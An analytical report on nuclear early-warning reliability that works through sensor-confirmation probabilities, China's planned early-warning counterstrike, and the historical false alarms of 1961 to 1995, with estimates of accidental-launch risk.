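A made-up example shows why independence matters so much. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack in a given period is 1 in 10 million. A satellite system and a radar system each detect 99 per cent of attacks. In a period without an attack, the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 10,000 for the satellite system and 1 in 1,000 for the radar system.

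In 10 billion such periods, about 1,000 would contain an attack, and the satellites would detect 990 of them. They would also give about a million false alarms in the other periods. The probability that an alarm is real is therefore 990 divided by 1,000,990, or about 0.1 per cent. That is nearly 10,000 times the probability of an attack before the alarm, but the alarm is still almost certainly false.

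The radar reports about 980 of the 990 detected attacks. If its errors are independent of the satellites' errors, it also reports an attack in 1 in 1,000 of their false alarms, or about 1,000 false alarms in total. When both systems report an attack, the probability that it is real is therefore about 50 per cent.

| Evidence | Real attacks reported | False reports | Probability of a real attack |
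| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peacetime, satellites only | 990 | 1,000,000 | About 0.1% |
| Peacetime, satellites and independent radar | 980 | 1,000 | About 50% |
| Peacetime, satellites and radar with a common cause | 980 | 100,000 | About 1% |
| Crisis, satellites only | 9,900,000 | 999,000 | About 91% |

*Counts are rounded and refer to 10 billion periods.*

In the third row, a single fault or deception can make both systems err together. This common cause might be a test tape loaded into a computer that handles data from both, or an enemy feeding false data into the network. If it makes the radar also err in 10 per cent of the cases where the satellites give a false alarm, 100,000 false reports pass the check and the probability falls to about 1 per cent.

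A better radar would hardly help if the sensors share a fault. Suppose engineers cut the radar's own false-alarm rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. With independent sensors, the probability of a real attack when both report one would rise from 50 to 99.9 per cent. With the shared fault, it would stay at about 1 per cent, because that fault causes almost all the remaining joint false alarms.

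In the last row the sensors are unchanged, but a crisis has raised the chance of an attack to 1 in 1,000. A report from the satellites alone now gives a probability of attack of about 91 per cent. Most of this confidence comes from the officers' estimate of the enemy's intentions, which no sensor has measured. If they have overestimated the danger tenfold, the correct figure is about 50 per cent. It is also about 50 per cent if their estimate is right but unusual military activity has made false alarms ten times more frequent.

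The crisis figures also show how much an attack on the radar could matter. If the radar is working and reports nothing, the probability of an attack drops from 91 to about 9 per cent. But if an attacker would blind the radar in half of all attacks, the same lack of a radar report lowers the probability only to about 83 per cent.

### How certain a leader would need to be

What a leader should do depends on both these probabilities and how bad each mistake would be. If *p* is the probability that the attack is real, we can compare launching before impact with waiting until after it.

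If there is no attack, launching causes a loss *C*, the cost of starting a nuclear war over a false alarm. If the attack is real, waiting causes a loss *G*, which is whatever the country would have gained by launching before impact. The expected loss from launching is (1 − *p*) × *C*, and the expected loss from waiting is *p* × *G*. Launching is the better choice only if

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *C*,

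which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *G*).

A confirmation threshold is the evidence a state must have before it allows a given response. One way to set it is to compare the harm of answering a false alarm, *C*, with the harm of waiting through a real attack, *G*. The state responds only if the probability that the attack is real is at least *C*/(*C* + *G*). If answering a false alarm is 100 times worse than waiting through a real attack, *C* is 100 and *G* is 1, so the threshold is 100/101, or about 99 per cent.

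Two independent sensors in peacetime and one sensor in a crisis both fall far short of the threshold. Two independent sensors in a crisis would pass easily, at 99.99 per cent. Including the common cause lowers that figure to about 99 per cent, so close to the threshold that a small change in any of the invented numbers would determine whether it passes.

*G* covers only what early launch adds, which can be much less than the total damage from the attack, because most of the deaths would happen whether or not the country launched early. *G* is small if enough weapons and leaders would survive for the country to retaliate later. If early retaliation would achieve nothing, *G* is zero and no sensor evidence could justify launching early. A real government would find it hard to agree on either value, and harder still to measure both on the same scale.

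The formula also treats the decision as a single choice. In practice, a radar report may arrive a few minutes later, and waiting for it does little harm as long as there is still time to launch before impact. Meanwhile, a leader can order bombers to take off or move to a safer place. These steps have a much lower *C* than firing missiles, so weaker evidence can justify them.

The calculation also leaves out other countries' reactions. An enemy may be more tempted to attack a country that it knows will wait, or to strike first if it fears that the country will launch over a false alarm. The threshold can therefore change the probability of attack used to calculate it. Detecting missiles correctly is also not enough to establish *p*, the probability of a nuclear attack by a particular enemy, because the president may still be wrong about the warheads they carry or the country that sent them.

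### Two standards in the American warning system

The same reasoning explains why the 2011 instruction requires "unambiguous" warning for North America but allows more false reports for forces overseas. A false warning of an attack on North America could contribute to a nuclear war, so *C* is very large.

Troops overseas who receive a false warning of a short-range missile may only have to take cover unnecessarily, but a late warning could get them killed. If missing a real attack is 100 times worse for them than responding to a false alarm, the threshold for responding is about a 1 per cent probability of attack.

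The overseas system's names for errors fit this priority. An operator's failure to report a real missile is a "mission failure", while a unit's report of one that doesn't exist is a "false report", which the unit must cancel immediately. A unit whose equipment keeps producing false data can shut off its outgoing messages until someone fixes the problem.

But both kinds of warning use the same satellites and control station, so a fault in the satellites or the station could affect both. Operators can also put a regional missile in the wrong category, and according to the instruction, the category triggers action at higher levels. Hayes fears that an error in a regional war could now spread through a centralised warning system within minutes. He notes that experts in the 1980s took some comfort from the looser links between regional commands, which might have contained such an error.

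The instruction allows for battle damage mainly by letting reports from the parts of the system built to keep working during an attack arrive later than in peacetime. These reports must still be unambiguous, and a damaged system seems unlikely to meet a standard that Hayes considers unrealistic for an intact one.

### China's early-warning counterstrike

China's military is building a warning system that could support launch on warning, but its rules for confirming an attack are not public. The Pentagon calls the planned option an "early warning counterstrike" and compares it to launch on warning. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security describes the ability to launch this quickly as a major departure from decades of Chinese policy.

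In *China’s Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) notes that China's white paper of November 2025 repeated its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. He attributes the expansion of China's arsenal above all to fear that American weapons could destroy its missiles and that missile defences could stop the survivors. An early-warning counterstrike is compatible with the pledge if the warning is correct, but if it is false, China would be the first to use nuclear weapons, even if its leaders intended only to retaliate.

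The Pentagon's December 2025 report gives the most detail about China's warning sensors. Korda explains that, according to the report, the country's infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars "probably can corroborate" the alert and add data, probably in time for leaders to launch a counterstrike before the first explosion. The report was still the latest edition in November 2026, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026).

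The infrared satellites belong to the TJS, or Huoyan-1, series. According to the Heritage Foundation, the Pentagon believes China probably added two with infrared sensors in 2024 and early 2025. China launched two more TJS satellites in July 2026, but the series also includes satellites for electronic spying and technology tests, so these two may not be for missile warning.

Korda concludes that, if the Pentagon is right, China's system appears to work much like those of the United States and Russia, with two types of sensor confirming an attack (dual phenomenology). Richter and Tom, writing three months later, judge that China's posture likely lacks dual phenomenology.

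Richter and Tom accept that China has built the satellites and radars it would need, but they doubt that it requires both to detect an attack before it launches. Korda's comparison goes further than the evidence allows, because the Pentagon's statement describes what the radars can probably do and doesn't show that Chinese commanders must wait for them.

Richter and Tom base much of their case on Chinese research into data fusion, in which a computer combines measurements from several sensors into one result. They argue that data fusion makes it harder to trace a warning back to the sensors behind it. Under time pressure, operators might trust a high-confidence combined result without checking whether two separate systems support it.

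Fusion can preserve the benefit of a second sensor. The calculation above is a simple form of fusion, since it combines two reports into one probability. But the combined figure can hide a disagreement between the sensors, such as a very strong infrared signal with no radar track. The fusion software can also become a common cause of failure, because one error in it affects how every sensor's data is assessed. Showing commanders the separate infrared and radar assessments alongside the combined one would avoid the first problem and make the second easier to notice.

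Richter and Tom also point to signs that China values speed over caution. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook, stresses rapid response but has very little on false alarms. An official at a Rocket Force research academy was praised for removing security measures that slowed command and control. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on artificial intelligence found more concern with missed detections than with false alarms.

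On the other side, they cite Chinese studies of how to suppress false alarms from infrared satellites, and a 2021 article in the military's newspaper that used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to warn against automated retaliation. Two Chinese military institutes also published an analysis in 2026 of the risk of artificial intelligence amplifying false data, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026). Most of this evidence concerns what researchers and officers write about and reveals little about the orders in a command centre. The American instruction from 2011 became public only in 2018, after a freedom of information request and with parts removed, so the lack of a published Chinese rule is weak evidence that none exists.

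Richter and Tom acknowledge that outsiders cannot judge this with high confidence. They would change their view given evidence that fused results were only advisory, that separate programs assessed each type of sensor, or that Chinese leaders were discussing false alarms more. Few of these signs had appeared by April 2026.

It is also uncertain whether China could carry out such a counterstrike today. *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture* (Logan and Saunders, 2025) found that China had the sensors, ready missiles and command arrangements for a rudimentary version, but did not appear to have adopted it. The Pentagon's report, published a month later, emphasised China's preparations. *The Pentagon’s New China Report* (Erickson, 2025) notes that China launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession in December 2024 and has probably loaded more than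 100 of its new silos.

Korda's team had not found enough evidence in satellite images to confirm the number of loaded silos. Even a loaded silo may hold a missile without a nuclear warhead. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that about 34 of China's roughly 620 warheads are on missiles or at bomber bases ready for use, and that the rest are in storage. If this is right, most of China's arsenal could not be launched in the half hour a warning might provide.

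## False alarms that reached commanders, and what stopped them

A second source of information ended most of the five well-known false alarms. None ended because commanders waited for an explosion, though waiting would also keep a false alarm from starting a war. The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 left detailed official records. For the Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Russian one of 1995, outsiders depend on a few personal accounts and on calculations of what the sensors could have detected.

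### November 1961: silence from the radars

On the night of 24 November 1961, all the lines between Strategic Air Command (SAC) and NORAD went dead. This also cut SAC off from the radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's list of nuclear mishaps, which follows Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety* where accounts differ, General Power at SAC headquarters had to work out whether an enemy had attacked or several supposedly independent lines, including commercial telephone circuits, had failed at the same moment.

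SAC alerted all its bases in the United States. B-52 crews started their engines but were told not to take off without further orders. SAC then radioed a B-52 already flying near the radar station at Thule, Greenland. Its crew called the station and reported that there had been no attack. The list does not record how long this took.

The lines failed together because they all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

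No sensor had reported a missile, so even launch on warning would not have allowed a launch. The danger was that SAC would take the silence as proof that an attack had destroyed the radars. A rule of waiting for an explosion would have barred retaliation on that inference, and the advance authority that some commanders then held already required confirmed nuclear strikes. The B-52 crew in effect checked for a strike by finding out whether Thule was still there.

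### November 1979: a simulated attack on the live screens

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at all four American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. The data came from a test scenario that had entered NORAD's live warning system. The staff in Cheyenne Mountain could not immediately tell that the attack was simulated, and the Pentagon centre convened a threat assessment conference. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the alarm to President Carter in a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979).

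The warnings at all four posts were little evidence of an attack, because the false data came from the same NORAD computer system. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the NORAD display did not match the data coming directly from the sensors. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars had detected none and the warning satellites showed no launches. Both systems were working. From this raw sensor data, officers concluded in less than six minutes that the alarm was false.

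Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, as did the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president could direct a nuclear war. Neither the president nor the secretary of defense was on board, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

Accounts still conflict on what the nuclear forces did. Brown told Carter in a memo that no nuclear-armed aircraft had responded and that no one had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) also describes missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs. Brown's memo reached the White House within two weeks and drew on official information,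 but he was defending the system.

The best-known story about this alarm may describe a different one, because sources disagree on its date. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, wrote that William Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account and Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) date the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980.

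June fits better than November, because the alarm on 3 June began shortly before 2.30 a.m. in Washington, while the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's list puts the November alarm at 8.50 a.m. The National Security Archive also quotes Odom as saying he had monitored the June conference call "last night".

Newspapers blamed someone at NORAD for loading the wrong tape, but in a 1980 letter published by the National Security Archive, NORAD's commander left open whether a person, the computer or both had caused the fault. He wrote that months of tests had failed to reproduce the exact fault. The Pentagon banned anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. NORAD later moved testing to a separate site.

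A rule of waiting for an explosion would have kept this alarm from causing a launch, but direct sensor data showed much sooner that it was false. If those feeds had been down, the simulated attack could have looked convincing until the first missiles were due and none landed. The rule would then have mattered a great deal, because the display showed submarine-launched missiles that could have arrived within 15 minutes.

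### June 1980: random 2s

Seven months later, false data reached the command posts again, this time because of faulty equipment. On 28 May 1980 the SAC display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the display at the alternate command centre showed 9,000 for about as long. NORAD began a technical investigation, but nobody convened a conference.

Shortly before 2.30 a.m. on 3 June, the SAC display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the count soon reached 200. According to Hart and Goldwater, SAC officers called NORAD, whose staff said they had no indication of any launch. SAC's duty controller still ordered the alert crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), Brown's memo to Carter, puts the order less than two minutes after the first display. Brown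 explained that SAC took this precaution even when it knew the data were ambiguous.

The display soon cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. Then the false data returned:

- Six minutes after the first display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles.
- After 12 minutes, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and the duty officer convened a missile display conference.
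- Soon afterwards, a display showed 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly landed already.
- After about 24 minutes, the duty officer upgraded the call to a threat assessment conference.
- That conference ended after 32 minutes, and SAC ended its alert a minute later.

Air force staff told the Senate inquiry that every command post had recognised the data as false within minutes, for three reasons. The direct feeds from the satellites and radars showed no missiles. The numbers did not follow any pattern that a real attack would produce. The command posts' displays also differed greatly from one another, and NORAD's own screen, which received its data by another route, never showed the false missiles.

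It is strange, then, that the Pentagon officer convened a more senior conference so late. The senators said he did it to end the incident and assure everyone there was no threat. Pavel Podvig calls this explanation too generous on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023). A NORAD log shows that its staff had judged the information false about nine minutes before the officer convened the conference.

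The senior conference also triggered other precautions. Pacific Command's airborne command post took off, according to the senators, after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. According to a fact sheet published by the National Security Archive, the president's command aircraft had taxied into position for take-off before an officer told its crew to stay there.

Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, adds that about 100 B-52 crews started their engines and that land-based missile crews went on higher alert. He says the alert ended after 3 minutes and 12 seconds, but Brown's memo and the NORAD log both support a duration of about half an hour.

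NORAD put its computers back into the same configuration to try to reproduce the error, and on 6 June it succeeded. SAC's screen showed 2,000 land-based missiles, the Pentagon's showed six and the alternate centre's showed 2,020. A software modification that should have caught the fault did not. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines, although NORAD was trying to reproduce this kind of error. The missile display conference ended within four minutes, but SAC stayed on alert until 17 minutes after the first display, a delay Podvig finds hard to justify.

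#### The cause and the repairs

Hart and Goldwater traced the alarms to a faulty chip in a communications device, which put the results of NORAD's analysis into messages and sent them to the other command posts. To check that the lines were working, the device constantly sent a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random, so different posts received different numbers. NORAD's staff could not see what their equipment was sending.

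Random 2s account for 200 or 2,020 missiles but, as Podvig points out, not for the 9,000 on 28 May or the six on 6 June. Brown also told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests. A later analysis by an outside company working with NORAD's engineers still identified the chip as the cause.

The senators listed several repairs:

- New software followed each message through the system to check that the output matched the input.
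- A new display showed NORAD what it was sending to the other posts, and an alarm sounded if a message reported attacking missiles.
- The message used for checking the lines no longer had a space for the number of missiles.

SAC also changed its procedure. Its duty officer had been under orders to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of an attack. Now, under most conditions, he had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. The National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD paper from July 1980, describes a similar condition, that SAC would not change its posture until NORAD expressed enough confidence in the warning or the sensors provided direct data.

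This was a confirmation gate, a rule that blocks a step in the response until specified independent evidence arrives. It applied to starting engines, a step crews could easily reverse, and it slowed the response slightly.

In 1985 the GAO, the audit office of Congress, put the cost of fixing the chip and the testing problems at more than $16 million. It also found that NORAD's system was still reporting false events.

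Waiting for an explosion would have prevented a launch in June 1980, provided that officers had looked for the explosion itself rather than relying on the computer display. The display falsely showed 220 missiles as having "already impacted." A computer can report that missiles have landed without any sensor detecting an explosion.

### September 1983: Petrov's five missiles

Retellings of the Soviet alarm of 1983 often go beyond the evidence by presenting a single officer as the last barrier to nuclear war. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), for example, says that only a doubting officer on night duty stopped the Soviets from launching.

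Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that checked warnings from Soviet satellites. The satellites had become part of the command system only that year. As Forden and colleagues recount, the system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Petrov believed that the Americans would start a war only with a massive attack, not with five missiles. He took no action.

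Petrov based his judgement on the number of missiles because he had little else to go on. Soviet radars could give about 15 minutes' warning, and the satellites were supposed to extend this to about 30, so the radars would have shown nothing for the first half of a missile's flight whether or not the attack was real. A fault that produced hundreds of false launches would have looked much more like the attack he expected.

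The usual explanation for the alarm, sunlight reflecting off clouds, is an inference. Forden and colleagues calculated that a line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base, a missile base in Montana, would have pointed at the sun when the alarm sounded. High clouds could have reflected far more infrared light to the satellite than usual. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a different angle, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

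It is also uncertain how close the alarm came to causing a launch. Petrov's job was to validate warnings and send them to the main early-warning command centre, not to decide whether to retaliate. His later account suggests that General Staff officers were calling him for more information, so the alarm may have reached them automatically. If so, he did not keep it from them, although his view could still have affected how they treated it. Forden and colleagues say it is unclear who could have authorised a launch, and they report no movements by nuclear forces.

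Even if Petrov had called the warning valid, senior officers and political leaders would have had to accept it and choose to retaliate. This alarm would not have led to a launch if, as Podvig argues, the Soviet Union had no launch-on-warning posture. But if it came to rely on one, as Blair argues, a rule requiring leaders to wait would have added protection.

Petrov later faced an investigation. He believed the investigators wanted to blame human error rather than admit that the Soviet Union had rushed a flawed system into service.

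### January 1995: a research rocket from Norway

Shortly after dawn on 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a rocket rising from an island off northern Norway. President Yeltsin took part in assessing the alarm, and Russia did not retaliate. Most accounts of the rest are reconstructions, because Russia has never released official details.

The rocket was a Black Brant XII, which NASA and Norwegian scientists had launched to study the northern lights. It was larger and had more stages than the rockets scientists usually launched there. Forden and colleagues compared its flight with that of an American Trident missile fired from a submarine. The Black Brant's first two stages fell away below the radars' horizon. The third burned out below the horizon but coasted into view behind the fourth, much as a Trident's discarded first stage would trail the missile. The rocket also shed its nose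 cone at about the same height and speed as a Trident would.

The rocket was flying away from Russia, but it crossed the path that missiles from the main American silo fields would take to Moscow. To Russian officers, it could have been a Trident missile meant to blind their radars with nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere before a larger attack.

Russia's satellites provided a check on the radar alarm because they were watching the American silos and would have detected a mass launch. Forden and colleagues infer that Russian leaders therefore knew no such attack was under way. But the satellites could not rule out further Tridents from the Atlantic or Pacific, which may explain why the alert reportedly lasted about ten minutes, until the rocket was near the top of its flight. It is not publicly known what Russia's nuclear forces did in the meantime.

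Some Western analysts saw the episode as a sign that Russia's command system was failing. Russian experts replied that the system had worked because it identified the threat as harmless. Forden and colleagues left that argument unsettled but warned that the result depended on satellites that Russia was losing. By 2000 those satellites could watch the American silos for at most 17 hours a day.

Waiting for an explosion would have ruled out retaliation for the rocket. But it would have been especially dangerous in the attack that Russian officers may have feared, because the first explosion would have blinded the radars and Tridents from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow within ten minutes of the first radar detection.

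### When officers looked for an explosion

During the Cuban missile crisis, the absence of a predicted explosion helped show that an alarm was false. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported an apparent attack just before 9 a.m. on 28 October 1962 and expected a missile to land near Tampa, Florida, at 9.02. The operators had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. Other radars that should have revealed the error were not operating. NORAD went on alert, but no explosion followed at the predicted time, and Moorestown then explained the mistake.

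That afternoon, a new radar station at Laredo mistook a satellite for two missiles over Georgia. NORAD thought the report came from Moorestown and considered it more reliable than it was. By the time NORAD's commander heard about it, nobody had reported an impact, so officers put little trust in the warning.

The Moorestown alarm is better evidence for waiting than any of the five main cases. It happened in an acute crisis, the supposed launch site was plausible, and no second radar was available. Waiting a few minutes showed that the alarm was false, and a single missile could not have destroyed America's nuclear forces in that time.

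Reports of explosions can also be false. During a power cut in the north-eastern United States in November 1965, circuit errors caused the Bomb Alarm System to show nuclear flashes at two cities, when it should have shown only lost connections. The command centre of the Office of Emergency Planning, a civilian agency, went on full alert, but the military apparently did not.

A real nuclear explosion could also have been an accident. In January 1968 a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons caught fire near Thule and crashed seven miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its bombs went off without causing a nuclear explosion, but the bombs' designers could not then guarantee this. A nuclear explosion would have triggered the bomb alarm and cut both Thule's direct radio link and the backup link through the B-52. SAC could easily have mistaken the explosion and loss of contact for a Soviet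 attack, and waiting for an explosion would not by itself have prevented that mistake.

### Were these alarms close to causing war?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had been in no way close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980. The equipment had produced false information, but people had judged it correctly and prevented any irreversible step. Brown wrote in a later memo, published by the National Security Archive, that there was "no chance" of anyone taking irretrievable action on ambiguous computer data.

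Borning agreed that the country had been "nowhere near" launching its missiles, because the officers had time to notice the errors and two independent types of sensor were unlikely to fail together in normal conditions. But he thought officers would be slower to dismiss an alarm during a conventional war or a severe crisis. Each side might also detect the other's precautions and raise its own alert, which would seem to confirm the original warning. Pentagon officials saw no increase in Soviet readiness after 3 June, but when asked, they would not promise that another false alert couldn't set off such a chain reaction.

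Sagan made a similar criticism. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the same false alarms could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or if relations had been worse. He also thought that by blaming a cheap chip or a careless technician, officials avoided asking why the system was designed so that one fault could have such wide effects.

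In a November 1979 note later published by the National Security Archive, State Department adviser Marshall Shulman said that such false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had written to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

The senators' conclusion about June 1980 is well supported, but human judgement may not be as reliable in other conditions. The officers had direct sensor data and displays that plainly disagreed. Podvig is struck that they still gave so much weight to the false numbers and followed their checklists for half an hour. The alarms of 1961, 1979, 1980 and 1995 also happened when there was no acute crisis between the two countries. Relations were much worse in 1983, but that alarm reported only five missiles.

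The senators asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. Brown was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead officers to ignore a real attack. Making officers more sceptical could help them dismiss false alarms, but it could also make them slower to recognise an attack. If the rule was to wait for an explosion before retaliating, officers could doubt an early warning without having to decide at once whether to launch.

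| Incident | What raised the alarm | What officers checked | Duration | What forces did | Effect of waiting for an explosion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 1961 | Lost contact with NORAD and the radar sites | Radio contact with Thule through a B-52 | Unknown | Bomber crews started engines | Silence alone could not justify retaliation |
| November 1979 | Simulated attack data in the live system | Direct satellite and radar data | Under 6 minutes | Fighters and a command aircraft took off; accounts of nuclear forces conflict | A backstop if the direct data had failed |
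| June 1980 | Faulty chip in a communications device | Direct sensor data and NORAD's assessment | 33 minutes on 3 June, 17 on 6 June | Bomber crews started engines both times; a command aircraft took off on 3 June | A backstop, if officers ignored the false report of impacts |
| September 1983 | Satellite error, probably caused by reflected sunlight | No second sensor in the known account; Petrov doubted an attack with five missiles | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on whether Soviet leaders would have launched on warning |
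| January 1995 | Research rocket that resembled a Trident | Probably satellites watching American silos | About 10 minutes | Unknown | No retaliation for the rocket, but a high cost if the feared attack had been real |

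## Estimates of the risk of launching on a false alarm

The well-known false alarms were a tiny fraction of the events that American warning officers handled. Several analysts have used official counts of those events to estimate how often a false alarm might lead to a launch. Their estimates range from about once a year to less than once in 19,000 years, mostly because the analysts make different assumptions about how much evidence a president would require and whether he would act on it.

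### What NORAD counted

Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences on possible threats, 78 in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980. Marsh's master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985), gave NORAD's figures for seven years.

| Year | Routine conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
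| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

The number of conferences on possible threats rose almost sixfold. Marsh attributed the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests, and a change in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's criteria for holding a conference. The rise therefore doesn't show that the system was becoming more dangerous.

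The senators listed four threat assessment conferences, the more serious kind, for 1979 and 1980, and Marsh's table adds two from 1978. Marsh called all six false alarms, although the one in March 1980 concerned real Soviet missiles. The one in October 1979 began when a radar picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit. Neither count includes the false alarm of 6 June 1980, because it never went beyond a missile display conference.

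The absence of threat assessment conferences after 1980 is also hard to interpret, because it may partly reflect a new procedure rather than fewer errors. Marsh wrote that by 1985 NORAD's commander would probably stop the process if the sensor sites had detected nothing. Under that procedure, the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 might not have led to a conference.

Computer and communications faults caused the most convincing American false alarms. The long series of conferences is poor evidence of how often such faults occurred, because the routine conferences all arose from the sensors. NORAD told the senators that computers and communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of this before June 1980.

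No comparable recent figures are public. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler noted in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013) that NORAD had released no false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s, so they had to use the same seven years of data as Marsh.

### How long an alarm stays unresolved

The estimates share a simple model in which false alarms arrive at random, at some average rate, and each takes a random time to resolve. The danger comes when officers have not resolved an alarm by the decision deadline, the last moment a president could order a launch before the suspected attack would land.

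Barrett and colleagues assumed that resolution times follow an exponential distribution, in which an alarm that has already lasted ten minutes is no closer to resolution than a new one. If the average time to resolve an alarm is *y* minutes, the chance that it is still unresolved after *w* minutes is

*e*^(−*w*/*y*).

They estimated that the average time to resolve an alarm was most likely 3.5 minutes, with a range of 1 to 6. At 3.5 minutes, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved at a 10-minute deadline is *e*^(−10/3.5), or 5.7 per cent. If the deadline is 30 minutes, when land-based missiles would arrive, the chance falls to 0.02 per cent, or about 1 in 5,300.

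These chances matter more when there are many alarms. NORAD held an average of 143 conferences a year on possible threats. At that rate, there would be about 12 in a 30-day crisis. If each counts as an alarm, the formula gives the following results.

| Average time to resolve an alarm | Deadline | Chance that a given alarm is unresolved | Chance of at least one unresolved alarm in 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
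| 3.5 minutes | 10 minutes | 5.7% | 49% |
| 3.5 minutes | 15 minutes | 1.4% | 15% |
| 3.5 minutes | 30 minutes | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 6 minutes | 10 minutes | 19% | 89% |
| 6 minutes | 15 minutes | 8% | 62% |
| 6 minutes | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 8% |

Moving the deadline to the time of impact therefore helps a great deal against a false report of land-based missiles, but less against a false report of submarine-launched missiles, which might be due after only 15 minutes.

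If no explosion occurs at the predicted time of impact, that also helps show that the alarm is false, as it did at Moorestown in 1962. Under a rule of launching only after a detonation, the chance of launching on an unresolved alarm would be zero instead of 1 in 5,300, provided that the explosion sensors made no mistake and the leader followed the rule.

The exponential formula may understate how often alarms last a long time. If the average is 3.5 minutes, an alarm as long as the 33-minute alert of 3 June 1980 should happen about once in 12,000 conferences, yet NORAD held only 999 on possible threats in the seven years. However, officers recognised long before the alert ended that the data were false, so 33 minutes may be the wrong duration to use. Barrett and colleagues listed this formula among the assumptions that most needed checking against real data.

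### Requiring one type of sensor or two

Marsh compared two policies that allow a launch before impact. Launch on warning lets the president act on a warning from one type of sensor, while launch under attack requires warnings from both infrared and radar sensors. She defined both terms more narrowly than the Joint Chiefs did.

For the one-sensor policy, Marsh divided the six threat assessment conferences by six years and got one false alarm a year. If the president retaliated every time, the average wait for an accidental nuclear war would be one year. She presented this as the minimum wait, because the alarm would also have to last long enough to persuade a president to act on a low-confidence warning.

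Under the two-sensor policy, two false alarms would have to overlap for at least 3 minutes, the time she allowed for carrying out a launch order. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, so the second alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. There are 525,600 minutes in a year. At one alarm a year, the chance of another in that window is

27 / 525,600 = 0.000051,

or about once in 19,467 years. For submarine missiles she used a window of 9 minutes, which gives 58,400 years. She thought the true waits would be longer still, because the two alarms would have to come from different types of sensor and agree roughly on where the missiles had come from and where they would land.

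Her table covers seven years, not six. Correcting this lengthens the wait for land-based missiles to about 26,500 years, which makes no practical difference. The result depends far more on what counts as a false alarm. If each of the 255 conferences on possible threats in 1983 counted as one, then by the same formula two would occur within 27 minutes of each other about three times a year. Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey had counted the conferences this way in a 1984 study. Marsh objected that NORAD didn't regard them as false alarms, since officers normally resolved them before anyone more senior had to make a decision.

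The long waits she calculates between double alarms also depend on the assumption that the two types of sensor fail independently. If 1 false alarm in 100 had a common cause that affected both types, a double alarm would happen about once a century rather than once in 19,467 years.

### False alarms during a crisis

Marsh assumed peacetime conditions, but Wallace, Crissey and Sennott examined a long crisis in *Accidental Nuclear War* (1986). They argued that leaders would have almost no time to tell a false alarm from an attack unless they adopted launch on warning, and that both superpowers seemed to expect to adopt it in a serious crisis. Using NORAD's data, they estimated a 50 per cent chance that a long crisis would include a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

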